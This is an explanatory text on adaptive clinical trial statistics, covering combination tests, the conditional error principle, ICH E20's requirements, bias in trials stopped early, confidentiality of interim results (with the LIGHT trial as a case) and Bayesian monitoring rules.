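In a hypothetical trial with two planned stages of 100 patients, Z₁ is 1.0 and the sponsor enlarges the second stage to 284, the most favourable size in the table. The second stage then gives a Z′ of 1.70. The pooled statistic is 1.97, which would count as a success, but the weighted statistic is 1.91, which would not. Under the weighted test, Z′ must exceed 1.77 whatever size the sponsor chooses for the second stage, so a useless drug's chance of success stays at 3.8%.

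The weighted statistic also has the same joint distribution over several looks as the z statistics of an unmodified trial, so a sponsor can change the sample size and still use the original O'Brien–Fleming or spending-function thresholds.

### The conditional error principle

A combination test requires the sponsor to divide the trial into stages and choose the formula before it starts. Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer removed that requirement in papers of 2001 and 2004. Their method uses the conditional error, the probability, given the data so far, that the original design would falsely reject a true null hypothesis. For a trial with one remaining analysis, it is the conditional power formula with the assumed effect θ set to zero:

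A = 1 − Φ( [c − B(t)] / √(1 − t) )

At any point, the sponsor may replace the rest of the trial with a new design whose false positive rate is no higher than A. A averages to the original α over all the interim results a useless drug could produce, so if the new design's false positive rate never exceeds A, its average can't exceed α. The sponsor doesn't need to have foreseen the change, or even planned an interim analysis at that point.

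In the example with a Z₁ of 1.0 halfway through, A is 3.8%. The sponsor could enrol 284 more patients and test them alone at a one-sided level of 3.8%, as the inverse-normal test also requires. The sponsor could also add a look halfway through the new stage. If an O'Brien–Fleming-type function is used to spend the 3.8%, the threshold for the new patients' z statistic is 2.71 at that look and just under 1.79 at the end.

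The method requires a fully specified original design. If the protocol left the final test or the stopping boundary vague, nobody can calculate A, and a sponsor who fills in the missing details after seeing the data can choose ones that make A larger. A can also be difficult to calculate when it depends on unknown quantities, such as the variance of the outcome in a small trial.

#### Patients who belong to both stages

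Both methods need second-stage evidence that the sponsor could not have predicted from the interim data. That is easy to arrange when each patient gives one quick result, but survival trials follow patients for years. Someone enrolled in the first stage may die in the second, and a board that has seen scans of that patient's tumour may have guessed that this would happen. If the board uses such guesses to decide how long the trial should run, the second-stage p-value no longer has the distribution the methods require.

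One remedy assigns all of an early patient's follow-up to the first stage and fixes in advance when that follow-up ends. If the trial is extended, the final test must ignore later data from those patients, according to *Sample Size Reassessment and Hypothesis Testing in Adaptive Survival Trials*. Leaving known deaths out of the main analysis may be hard for a sponsor to defend to doctors, even if it is statistically correct. Irle and Schäfer's conditional error method for survival trials also bars the sponsor from changing recruitment before the originally planned number of deaths has occurred.

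### Following the rule or fixing the formula

A sponsor can also keep the pooled test, specify exactly how the design will depend on the interim result, and calculate a threshold that accounts for that rule. For example, a hypothetical protocol might triple the size of the second stage when Z₁ is between 0 and 1.2 and leave it unchanged otherwise. The ordinary threshold of 1.96 would then give a false positive rate of 2.9%, and raising the threshold to 2.03 would bring the rate back to 2.5%.

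That calculation is correct only if the board follows the rule. If the board instead chose the second-stage size to suit the first-stage result, anywhere from the planned size to three times that size, the false positive rate could reach 2.6%. If it could also shorten the trial or claim success once Z₁ exceeded 2.03, the rate could reach 4.2%. With a combination test or the conditional error principle, the board could make any of these changes in sample size without raising the rate above 2.5%.

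Mehta, Mukhopadhyay and Posch (2025), in *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs*, draw the same distinction. They add that the rule-based approach is harder in a trial with several hypotheses, because the statistician must find the combination of real and absent effects that gives the highest error rate, or simulate a large, representative set of combinations.

An intermediate method restricts the direction of the change instead of specifying every response. At the halfway look, enlarging the trial makes a false positive more likely only when Z₁ is below 1.39. Above that value, extra patients lower the chance of a false positive, because the second stage that maximizes it is smaller than planned. With a Z₁ of 1.5, tripling the second stage lowers the chance from 10.2% to 8.1%. Conditional power under the current trend also reaches 50% at a Z₁ of 1.39. Chen,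 DeMets and Lan showed in 2004 that a sponsor who enlarges a trial only above that point can keep the ordinary test. The board may then choose how many patients to add, but it may not add any when Z₁ is lower.

| Method | Fixed before the trial | Open at the interim analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test with a recalculated threshold | Stage sizes, the full adaptation rule and the final threshold | Nothing |
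| Enlargement only when conditional power is at least 50% | Planned size, final threshold and the 50% limit | How many patients to add |
| Product of p-values | First-stage test, the product formula and its threshold | Size, allocation and test for the second stage |
| Weighted inverse-normal test | First-stage test, weights and thresholds | Size, allocation and test for the second stage |
| Conditional error | The whole original design, including its final test and any spending function | Whether and when to change, and the design of everything that follows |

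In a survival trial, the statistician may want to choose a second-stage test that gives more weight to early or late deaths. If the first stage suggests that the drug takes months to work, a test that emphasises late deaths may have more power in the second stage. *Adaptive Weight Selection for Time‐To‐Event Data Under Non‐Proportional Hazards* uses combination tests for this kind of adaptation, which it argues statisticians have neglected.

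#### What ICH asks for

ICH's E20 draft allows analysis methods that require strict adherence to the planned adaptation rule, but generally recommends methods that tolerate departures from it. Its example is a trial that plans to choose between two doses on efficacy alone. At the interim analysis, the doses work equally well, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. The board should be able to choose the lower dose, and a method that tolerates departures lets it do so without damaging the analysis. The protocol should acknowledge that departures are possible and list what might cause them. If the method requires strict adherence, the protocol should document why adherence matters.

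ICH wants a written rule even when the analysis doesn't depend on one. For changes in sample size, it recommends tests with pre-specified weights, along with the rule the sponsor expects to follow and a minimum and maximum size. Without a rule, nobody can calculate the trial's power or expected sample size, and the board may not understand or agree with what the sponsor wants it to do. A larger trial can also reach significance with a smaller observed effect, so ICH asks sponsors to consider in advance which effects would be clinically meaningful.

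Some changes need less protection. A sponsor may enlarge a trial only because outcomes vary more than it assumed, without knowing who received which treatment. ICH accepts that the ordinary test may then be adequate in a reasonably large superiority trial with a continuous endpoint. It warns that the same practice can raise the error rate in a non-inferiority trial.

Response-adaptive randomisation, which sends more new patients to the arm that is doing better, needs more protection against bias. Suppose patients who enrol later are healthier, and the trial has by then shifted towards the new drug. The drug group will contain more of the healthier patients, so the drug will look effective even if it does nothing. ICH suggests changing the allocation ratio at only one or a few interim analyses and combining the stages with pre-specified weights. Within each stage, both arms then have the same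 mix of early and late patients, so a gradual change in who enrols doesn't favour either arm.

The conditional error principle can control the false positive rate for many of the unplanned changes that E20 excludes. The exclusion is still understandable, because a regulator can't tell from a valid p-value why the sponsor changed the trial or whether the revised trial still addresses a useful question.

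### Changing the endpoint or the population

A combination test controls the false positive rate for the null hypothesis that both p-values test. If the sponsor changes the endpoint between stages, the p-values test different hypotheses, and the combined result means something different.

In a hypothetical trial, the first stage tests a drug's effect on pain and gives a p-value of 0.001. The sponsor then switches to sleep, and the second stage gives a p-value of 0.5. The product of the two p-values is 0.0005, which is below the threshold of 0.0038. The test correctly rejects the joint hypothesis that the drug affects neither pain nor sleep, but this doesn't support a claim about sleep, because the second-stage p-value of 0.5 is the only evidence on sleep.

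Switching to a subgroup of patients raises the same problem and adds another, because the sponsor usually picks the group that did best by luck. Closed testing handles both problems. To claim an effect in the subgroup, the sponsor must reject both the hypothesis of no effect there and the joint hypothesis of no effect in either the subgroup or the whole population, using a combination test for each.

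Suppose the first stage enrols everyone and gives p-values of 0.20 for the whole population and 0.04 for patients with a genetic marker. The sponsor then enrols only patients with the marker. For the joint hypothesis, a Bonferroni correction doubles the smaller first-stage p-value to 0.08. The next table combines the stages with equal weights for two possible second-stage results.

| Null hypothesis | First-stage p-value | Combined Z if the second-stage p-value is 0.03 | Combined Z if it is 0.12 |
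|---|---|---|---|
| No effect in marker patients | 0.04 | 2.57 | 2.07 |
| No effect in marker patients or the whole population | 0.08 | 2.32 | 1.82 |

If the second-stage p-value is 0.03, both combined statistics exceed 1.96 and the sponsor can claim an effect in marker patients. If it is 0.12, the subgroup test succeeds but the joint test fails, so the sponsor can't make the claim. The joint test is required because the sponsor chose between two populations after seeing the data.

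The conditional error principle can replace the combination formula here. *Optimizing subgroup selection in two‐stage adaptive enrichment and umbrella designs* starts from a reference design with the same mix of subgroups in both stages. It calculates the conditional error of each individual and joint hypothesis test under that design, and requires the new tests to preserve those values.

Mehta and colleagues extend both approaches to the graphs from the previous section. Their example is a schizophrenia trial with two doses, a primary endpoint for overall symptoms and a secondary endpoint for negative symptoms, such as withdrawal and lack of emotion. After the first stage, the sponsor may drop a dose, change the sample size or redraw the graph to reflect new priorities. If the correlation between the endpoints is unknown, the statistician can't calculate the conditional error of a joint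 test directly and instead uses an extension that limits the sum of the separate conditional errors for the hypotheses involved.

In one set of simulations, the conditional error method had more power than the p-value combination test in every scenario tested, both for detecting at least one real effect and for detecting all of them. This favours the conditional error method for trials with several doses and endpoints, though the combination test is easier to explain to a board.

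A sponsor still cannot search freely for a favourable group, because the joint test has to include every candidate and each one added makes the test harder to pass. ICH asks sponsors to name the candidate populations before the trial, justify any cut-off that defines them, and base the choice on earlier trials or biological evidence. If the trial continues in the whole population, the sponsor should also say what result in the patients outside the targeted group would justify a claim for everyone.

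### Efficiency and unequal weights

Anastasios Tsiatis and Cyrus Mehta argued in 2003 that changing the sample size in response to the observed effect is inefficient. They showed that for any such design, there is a group sequential test that does uniformly better. A trial that starts small and grows when the results are disappointing adds patients where the evidence is weakest. A group sequential trial is designed for the larger size from the start and stops early when the evidence is strong.

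The result has practical limits. The superior group sequential test may need a look at every sample size at which the adaptive trial could have ended, and each look takes work. The sponsor must also commit to the maximum size at the start, while a small company may be able to raise the money only after a promising interim result. The comparison also assumes that the adaptation follows a known rule, so it doesn't cover how to respond to a safety problem or news from another trial. The argument against planning to resize a trial when a group sequential design would do is persuasive, but it is much weaker against using a combination test in case the plan has to change, since the inverse-normal version loses no power if the plan stays the same.

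Carl-Fredrik Burman and Christian Sonesson objected to the weights in 2006. A weighted test fixes how much each stage counts, so each patient in an enlarged stage counts for less than a patient in the other stage. If the second stage grows from 100 patients to 400, each of its patients counts half as much as one in the first. Statisticians usually hold that equally informative observations should count equally and that a test should depend only on the data's overall summary.

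The problem is worse when a stage shrinks. In a hypothetical trial with two planned stages of 100 patients, Z₁ is 0.8 and the sponsor cuts the second stage to four patients, whose results give a Z′ of 2.0. The weighted statistic is 1.98, a success, but the pooled statistic is only 1.18. Few doctors would accept that four patients had proved the drug works. The false positive rate is still 2.5%, because four patients on a useless drug are no more likely to reach a Z′ of 2.0 than 100 are. But the conclusion still looks absurd, and the error rate alone seems inadequate to defend it.

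A sponsor can prevent such cases by forbidding reductions in the second stage, or by requiring both the weighted and the pooled test to succeed. Requiring both can't raise the error rate, and it would have ruled out the four-patient result. The unequal weights matter much less for ordinary enlargements. When the second stage triples in size, the weighted test loses about as much power as discarding 7% of the patients would, which seems an acceptable loss for a valid result.

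Graf and colleagues also quote critics who complain that adaptive tests "appear mysterious to all but the specialist in adaptive design". They describe a trial of indacaterol, a lung drug, that avoided such tests. It started with four doses, chose two after 14 days of treatment and followed patients for 26 weeks. The sponsor used a Bonferroni correction, which its statisticians admitted was somewhat conservative but valued for its simplicity. This was reasonable because the sample sizes were fixed in advance. If the sponsor had also resized the trial after seeing the results, the correction might not have controlled the false positive rate.

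### Industry's response to E20

The draft requires "a clear and compelling justification" for a proposed adaptive design, including a comparison with non-adaptive alternatives. During the consultation, EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry federation, objected that the repeated demands for justification give regulators opportunities to reject designs that follow all the key principles (European Medicines Agency, *Overview of comments received*, 2026). It argued that sponsors should often have to justify non-adaptive designs too, because a trial with no interim analysis may keep treating patients long after the data could have shown that the drug was failing. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reported that several companies and industry groups raised the same objection but praised the guideline overall.

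EFPIA has a good case for group sequential designs. Sponsors have used them for decades, and ICH writes in the draft that a carefully planned interim analysis may add minimal uncertainty. EFPIA's case is weaker for a trial that might change its dose, population and size together. Each change adds decisions that someone could make to suit the data, and regulators have less experience judging the results of such trials.

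Another EFPIA entry criticises the preference for flexibility. It objects to ICH's repeated use of "anticipated" to describe a rule, because the word leaves unclear whether a design is fully specified or only offers a range of options. It also warns that methods that allow departures from the rule may have to be so conservative that the adaptive design loses its advantage. Berry Consultants (2025), a firm that designs adaptive trials, had published comments on the draft that begin with the same words as this entry, so the argument may have come from the firm.

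This criticism is fair for designs whose advantage comes from an exact rule, such as one optimised by simulation. It is less convincing for a single change in sample size, where the loss from fixed weights is usually small. EFPIA also asked whether a sponsor could acknowledge that safety findings might override the rule, and adjust if that happened, since nobody can simulate such events in advance. A combination test already allows this without inflating the false positive rate, provided the sponsor named the hypotheses and fixed the formula before the trial.

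## Estimating the effect and keeping interim results confidential

Stopping boundaries and combination tests limit how often a useless drug succeeds, but they don't make the estimate of the drug's effect accurate. Doctors need an accurate estimate to weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects and cost. A trial that stops early because its results look good tends to overestimate the effect, and statisticians can only partly correct this error. They can't correct for how people change their behaviour after learning the interim results, so trials also restrict who may see those results.

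### Why early stopping inflates the estimate

*Interim Monitoring* explains the bias with two independent estimates of the same effect. An investigator looks at the first and reports it alone if it is very large, but otherwise averages it with the second. A first estimate that is much too high by luck is therefore reported without averaging, while one that is too low is always averaged.

A hypothetical trial of a blood pressure drug enrolls 330 patients, which gives a single analysis 90% power if the drug lowers pressure by 5 points. The trial has one interim look, halfway through, with an O'Brien–Fleming-type z-score threshold of 2.963. The standard error at that look is 2.18 points, so the trial stops only if the estimated reduction is at least 6.5 points. If the true reduction is exactly 5 points, every trial that stops halfway will overstate it.

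| True effect (points) | Chance of stopping halfway | Average estimate if the trial stops | Average estimate if it continues | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.5% | 7.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 25% | 7.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 76% | 8.9 | 6.6 | 8.3 |

The boundary means that a useless drug rarely stops the trial. When one does, the estimated effect averages 7.1 points, close to the 7.8 for a drug that works as planned. The estimate from a stopped trial is therefore a poor guide to the true effect unless that effect is large.

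The average bias across all trials is small, because trials that continue slightly underestimate the effect. Walter, Guyatt and colleagues derived formulas for these errors in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)* (2019) and found that the overall bias is usually less than 10% of the true benefit. They were most concerned about trials that stop when stopping was unlikely, as in the first two rows of the table.

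### Stopped trials compared with completed ones

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured the difference in published trials. They matched 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not but addressed the same 63 questions. Reviewers who couldn't see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare.

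For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the completed trials. (Relative risk is the risk of the outcome with treatment divided by the risk without it.) The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

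The gap depended heavily on how many outcome events the stopped trial had recorded. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. Having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference once the researchers adjusted for the number of events.

Several statisticians objected that the comparison was unfair. Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that trials with large effects are the ones that stop early, so the researchers had grouped trials by their results and then compared those results. In another letter published with theirs, Berry, Carlin and Connor compared this grouping to moving patients who did well into the treatment group after a trial had ended.

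The blood pressure example supports the objection. When the true effect is 5 points, the average estimate from stopped trials is 71% higher than the average from completed trials, but only 55% higher than the truth. Goodman and colleagues also argued that averaging several trials removes the problem, and that leaving out the stopped ones would create a bias. In the example, if a reviewer weights each trial by its information, so that a stopped trial counts half as much as a completed one, the average is exactly 5.0, but it falls to 4.5 if the stopped trials are left out.

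A fairer comparison would use trials of fixed size that also had unusually good results. Freidlin and Korn (2009), in *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit*, simulated this comparison for O'Brien–Fleming and Haybittle–Peto boundaries. They concluded that stopping with at least half the information has a negligible impact on estimation if the trial has adequate power and a well-designed monitoring plan. If the blood pressure trial had no interim look, the best quarter of its results would average 7.0 points, compared with 7.8 for the quarter of trials that stop halfway. Most of the excess over 5 comes from selecting the best results, though the remaining 0.8 points seem a little more than negligible.

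Bassler and colleagues replied that real trials don't behave like simulations. Journals are more likely to publish successes, and an apparent success can discourage anyone from running another trial, so the averaging that should correct the estimate may never happen. When they compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio was still 0.85. They suggested the best figure was 0.71, 0.85 or something in between.

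Both groups made a reasonable point about how the stopped trials were matched with completed ones. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney noted that for the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, two of the three completed trials enrolled patients whose cancer had already spread, while the stopped trial treated patients after surgery. The only completed trial in similar patients showed an equally large benefit. Bassler and colleagues answered that the ratio for all the blood and cancer trials in their review was 0.75, close to the overall figure.

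The critics are right that 0.71 exaggerates the bias from early stopping. But a doctor who reads about one small trial that stopped early has no similar trials to average it with, and should expect the true effect to be smaller than reported. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed, and recommended adjusting the estimate, which they thought investigators did too rarely. But they did not think this bias justified keeping trials running when a treatment clearly saves lives.

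### Adjusted estimates and intervals

Suppose the blood pressure trial stops halfway with an estimate of 7.3 points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval, which assumes a single analysis at a fixed time, runs from 3.0 to 11.6.

Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull developed repeated confidence intervals in the 1980s. At each look, the interval's margin is the standard error multiplied by the stopping threshold instead of by 1.96. The halfway interval is 7.3 ± 2.963 × 2.18, or 0.8 to 13.8. There is a 95% chance that the intervals at every look all contain the true effect, so a reader can rely on them even if the board ignored its stopping rule. However, they are wide and still centred on the inflated estimate.

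A p-value requires a different adjustment. It is the probability that a useless drug would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed, but when trials can stop at different times, "extreme" has several possible meanings. For example, a trial that stops halfway with a z statistic of 3.0 has an estimated effect of 6.5 points, while one that finishes with a z statistic of 3.5 has an estimated effect of only 5.4 points. Which result is more extreme depends on whether they are ranked by z statistic or by estimated effect.

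Stage-wise ordering ranks any success at an earlier look above any result at a later one. The lecturer prefers this ordering because the p-value then doesn't depend on looks that haven't happened yet. If the trial stops halfway, the p-value is the same as in an ordinary test. If it finishes with a Z of 2.10, the one-sided p-value rises from 0.0179 to 0.0185, because it includes the chance that a trial of a useless drug would have stopped earlier. The p-value agrees with the stopping boundary, and statisticians can use the same ordering to calculate a confidence interval.

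The median-unbiased estimate is the effect size at which a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have a 50% chance. Over many trials, it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The ordinary estimate is too high in about 53% of blood pressure trials when the true effect is 5. With stage-wise ordering, a trial that finishes with an ordinary estimate of 5.0 has a median-unbiased estimate of about 4.9.

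However, if a trial stops at its first look, its estimate stays at 7.3 because there were no earlier looks to account for. The estimate is median-unbiased over all trials, including those that continue, so it doesn't remove the excess in the ones that stop. A statistician could correct for that excess by reading the earlier table backwards, but then an estimate of 7.8 would become 5, 7.3 would become 2.5, and 7.1 would become zero. This correction is hard to use on its own because small differences in the estimate change the result so much.

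In its E20 draft, ICH expects the main estimate to have little or no bias and asks sponsors to plan adjusted estimates and intervals in advance. It also warns that if a sponsor chooses the treatment or dose that looks best at an interim analysis, the estimate of its effect will be inflated on average, even if the choice was based on a different outcome that predicts the main one.

### Who may see the interim results

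If doctors hear that a drug is doing poorly halfway through a trial, they may stop enrolling patients, and patients may stop taking it. If they hear that it is doing well, they may enrol different kinds of patients or judge outcomes differently. ICH considers such changes difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for. It recommends withholding each treatment group's interim results from participants, investigators and the sponsor, even if the groups are labelled only A and B. This also applies to open-label trials, where everyone knows which treatment each patient receives but doesn't need to see the totals.

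An independent data monitoring committee (also called a data and safety monitoring board) reviews the results instead. A separate group of statisticians, preferably from outside the sponsor, prepares the committee's reports and does no other work on the trial. The committee sends its recommendations to designated sponsor staff who are not on the trial team. These staff should usually be able to carry out a recommendation without seeing the results behind it. If the committee recommends stopping early, it can share the main efficacy and safety results so that the sponsor can decide.

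The committee itself should know which group is which. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the committee chose to remain blinded. In September 1988 it saw 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests in one arm and 19 in the other, and decided not to stop the trial, whichever arm was the placebo. The arm with 19 turned out to be receiving the active drugs. The lecture advises against blinding committees, because blinded members waste time considering what they would do if the results went either way.

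Withholding the interim results may not keep them confidential if the trial changes in response to them. Suppose the protocol for the blood pressure trial says that the sponsor will set the total size to give 90% power for the effect estimated at the interim analysis, which requires 330 × (5/estimate)² patients. If the sponsor announces a new target of 516 patients, anyone who knows the rule can work out that the interim estimate was 4.0 points.

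ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sample sizes, so that each covers a wide range of estimates. The sponsor can also put the exact rule in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, and tell trial sites only that enrolment has not yet reached its target. Some information still gets out. For example, when a group sequential trial continues after an interim look, outsiders can infer that its results probably didn't cross the stopping boundary.

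### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial failed because its sponsor disclosed an interim result. It tested whether naltrexone–bupropion, a weight-loss drug sold as Contrave, increases the risk of major cardiovascular events such as heart attacks and strokes. The trial randomised 8,910 people who were overweight or obese and had a raised cardiovascular risk, almost equally, to the drug or placebo. *Effect of naltrexone-bupropion on major adverse cardiovascular events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes two planned analyses. After about 87 events, a confidential analysis would test whether the drug could double the rate of events (a hazard ratio of 2.0). After 378 events, the final analysis would test for a hazard ratio of 1.4.

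By the first analysis, events had occurred in 59 people on placebo and 35 on the drug, a hazard ratio of 0.59. This ruled out a doubling of risk, and the FDA approved the drug in 2014. The sponsor, Orexigen, had agreed with the FDA not to disclose the result, according to MDedge's *No LIGHT shed on CV safety of naltrexone-bupropion*. But Orexigen filed patent and securities documents claiming a cardiovascular benefit, and shared the result widely within the company and with business partners, as TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports.

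The data did not justify the claimed 41% reduction in risk. The event counts give a z statistic of about 2.5, while an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary for benefit requires about 4.3 at a quarter of the information. The matching repeated confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from about 0.24 to 1.50, which excludes a doubling of risk but not the possibility that the drug had no effect or increased the risk by half.

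The trend reversed in the second quarter of the planned events, with 43 events on placebo and 55 on the drug, according to the medical education site PACE-CME. This brought the totals to 102 and 90, a ratio of about 0.88. More people died from other causes on the drug (26) than on placebo (17), and including these deaths left the two groups almost equal.

The academic leaders of the trial recommended ending it after the interim data became public, and the sponsor agreed. Steven Nissen, who led the study, told TCTMD that the committee had not wanted to stop but had no choice. Even before the public release, FDA had decided that the trial could no longer meet the safety requirement attached to the drug's approval, because the sponsor's business staff knew the results. The Pharmaceutical Journal quotes FDA as calling this "an unacceptable breach of confidentiality".

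Cleveland Clinic's *Controversial Study Evaluating Cardiovascular Safety of Anti-Obesity Drug Inconclusive* (2016) attributes the uncertain conclusion to the trial having only half its planned events. A repeated confidence interval based on the final counts would run from about 0.57 to 1.35, with the upper end just below the limit of 1.4. But that calculation assumes knowledge of the interim results did not affect the trial, so the investigators' caution seems right.

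In an editorial quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty warned that repeated breaches of confidentiality could force the FDA to require full safety trials before approval. Patients would then wait longer for new drugs, including those from companies that had kept their results confidential.

### What ICH asks sponsors to record

Under E20, sponsors should document an adaptive trial twice, in submissions to regulators before it starts and in the application for approval afterwards. The plan must precisely define each estimand, which is a quantity the trial is meant to estimate. For example, if the trial might switch from all patients to a subgroup, the effect in each population is a separate estimand.

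| Subject | Before the trial | In the application for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptations | Reasons for adapting, possible changes, the expected rule and all candidate estimands | Changes made, whether they followed the rule, and reasons for any departure |
| Interim analyses | Planned number and timing | Actual number and timing, and the results used for decisions |
| Statistics | Methods for interim decisions and final analysis, with the design's expected performance | Estimates, confidence intervals and p-values that account for the design |
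| Access to results | Who will see what, how the sponsor will control access, and where it will keep records | Audit results, known breaches and the date of sponsor unblinding |
| Monitoring committee | Members, roles and procedures | Minutes of its open and closed meetings |

Sponsors should also compare the patients enrolled, the pace of enrollment, and the share of patients who kept taking the treatment before and after each interim analysis. A marked difference between stages could be due to leaked information or to chance. In LIGHT, the difference between the two quarters would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence if someone tested the difference because the trend had reversed.

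When a sponsor relies on simulations to show that a design works, ICH asks for the assumptions, the results and any custom code. It suggests that 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario may be needed to estimate the Type I error rate. With 100,000 trials, the standard error of an estimated 2.5% rate is 0.05 percentage points. With 1,000, it would be 0.5 points, too large to distinguish 2.5% from 3%.

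Sponsors should send regulators the adaptation rule before the trial begins, even if the rule is confidential, so that regulators can later check that nobody wrote it to fit the data.

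## Bayesian monitoring and the dispute over stopping rules

Every correction described so far makes a trial's conclusion depend on what the investigators planned as well as on what they observed. A final z statistic of 2.2 counts as a success if nobody looked at the data earlier, but not if the board used Pocock's boundary with five looks. Some statisticians think this is a mistake. They argue that a board's plans can't change how well a drug works, so the same data should support the same conclusion whatever the plan was.

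### The same results under two plans

Suppose two investigators each test a drug on matched pairs of patients, giving it to one patient in each pair and recording which patient does better. In both studies, the treated patient does better in 11 of 14 pairs. One investigator had planned to test exactly 14 pairs. The other had planned to stop once the untreated patient had done better in three pairs, which happened at the fourteenth pair.

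If the drug is useless, each pair is a coin toss. The chance of at least 11 wins in 14 pairs is 2.9%, but the chance of at least 11 wins before the third loss is only 1.1%. At a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, only the investigator who waited for the third loss can claim success.

The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. If the drug wins each pair with probability p, the likelihood is 364p¹¹(1 − p)³ under the fixed plan and 78p¹¹(1 − p)³ under the other. The constants cancel when we compare two values of p, so under either plan the data are 10.8 times as probable if the drug wins 75% of pairs as if it wins 50%.

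The likelihood principle holds that the likelihood function contains all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity, and that functions differing only by a constant multiplier carry the same evidence. Alan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that it follows from two principles many statisticians already accepted, though statisticians still dispute his proof. Anscombe (1963) applied the principle to medicine in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book by Armitage. He considered error rates inappropriate for interpreting data, and wanted trials planned around the ethical duty not to continue an inferior treatment unnecessarily.

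### Cornfield's argument

The biostatistician Jerome Cornfield made the best-known case against adjusting for repeated looks at the data in a 1966 paper, which Etz (2016), in *The next steps*, recommends to newcomers to Bayesian statistics. In one of Cornfield's examples, an investigator just misses significance at the 5% level and asks how many more observations would be enough to reach it. If the investigator would have published a significant result at the first test, no number is enough, because that test already used the full 5% and any further chance of rejecting the null hypothesis takes the total above it. Cornfield thought it absurd that no amount of new data could provide the evidence that a slightly luckier first test would have.

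A Bayesian analysis avoids this problem. It starts with a prior distribution, which states how probable each size of effect was before the trial, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)

If the board bases its decision to stop only on the data in the analysis, its stopping rule adds no factor to the likelihood that depends on the effect θ. The same data therefore give the same posterior whether the board looked once or fifty times. Later Bayesian trialists, including Donald Berry and David Spiegelhalter, built monitoring methods on this result. A board can stop when the posterior probability of a benefit is high enough, and it can add looks without recalculating the threshold.

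According to a history in the James Lind Library, Cornfield began his last major article on the subject, in 1976, by asserting that statistical methods could never give unique, unequivocal answers to problems of design and analysis.

### What repeated looks do to a Bayesian rule

Frequentists answer that a regulator decides on many drugs and needs to limit how often the ineffective ones pass. A rule that ignores the number of looks doesn't do this. With a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, the posterior probability that the effect is positive is Φ(Z), which exceeds 97.5% exactly when Z exceeds 1.96. A board that stops when the posterior probability of either a positive or a negative effect passes 97.5% at any of five looks is therefore running the uncorrected test, which has a 14% false positive rate.

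The board can lower this rate by raising the posterior threshold or by using a sceptical prior, which is centred on no effect and makes large effects improbable. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and as much information as a fraction t₀ of the planned trial. The posterior probability of a positive effect then exceeds 97.5% when

Z(t) > 1.96 × √(1 + t₀/t)

The prior has the most influence at early looks, when there are few data to outweigh it. The table shows the effect of each change under a sceptical prior that carries as much weight as a quarter of the trial's data.

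| Rule at five equally spaced looks | z thresholds | Two-sided false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, posterior above 97.5% | 1.96 at every look | 14.2% |
| Flat prior, posterior above 99.2% | 2.41 at every look | 5% |
| Sceptical prior, posterior above 97.5% | 2.94, 2.50, 2.33, 2.25, 2.19 | about 5.3% |

The higher threshold reproduces Pocock's boundary, and the sceptical prior gives a boundary that falls over time, though less steeply than O'Brien–Fleming. This prior is not extreme, since in a trial designed for 90% power with a single analysis, it gives the drug about a 5% chance of working at least as well as planned.

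A smooth prior like this one doesn't control the error rate if the trial can continue indefinitely, because a useless drug will eventually cross the threshold. Cornfield replied that anyone worried about rejecting a true null hypothesis must think it could be true, and should give it some prior probability. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance that the drug has no effect at all. For the posterior probability of an effect to reach 97.5%, the data must be at least 39 times as probable if the drug works as they are if it doesn't. The outcomes that meet this condition have a total probability of at most 1 if the drug works, so their total probability is at most 1/39, or 2.6%, if it doesn't.

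That limit holds for any number of looks, and e-values are based on the same reasoning. But relying on the limit makes stopping harder. If the alternative is the planned effect in a trial with 90% power, Z must reach 3.25 at the first of five looks and 2.75 at the last.

### What a posterior probability guarantees

A Bayesian analysis offers a different guarantee from a limit on Type I error. If the prior matches the actual distribution of effects among the drugs being tested, 98% of the trials that stop with a 98% posterior probability of benefit involve a drug that works, whatever the stopping rule.

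The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong, and the error is larger at early looks. If drug effects follow the sceptical prior in the table but the board uses a flat one, then when Z is 1.96 at the first of five looks, the board calculates a 97.5% probability of benefit, while the correct figure is 90%. With the same Z at the last look, the board still calculates 97.5%, and the correct figure is 96%.

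This sceptical prior also shrinks the estimated effect. In the blood pressure trial from the previous section, it reduces the estimate at the halfway look from 7.3 points to 4.9. The lower estimate would be close to the truth if the true effect was 5 points, but still too high if it was 2.5.

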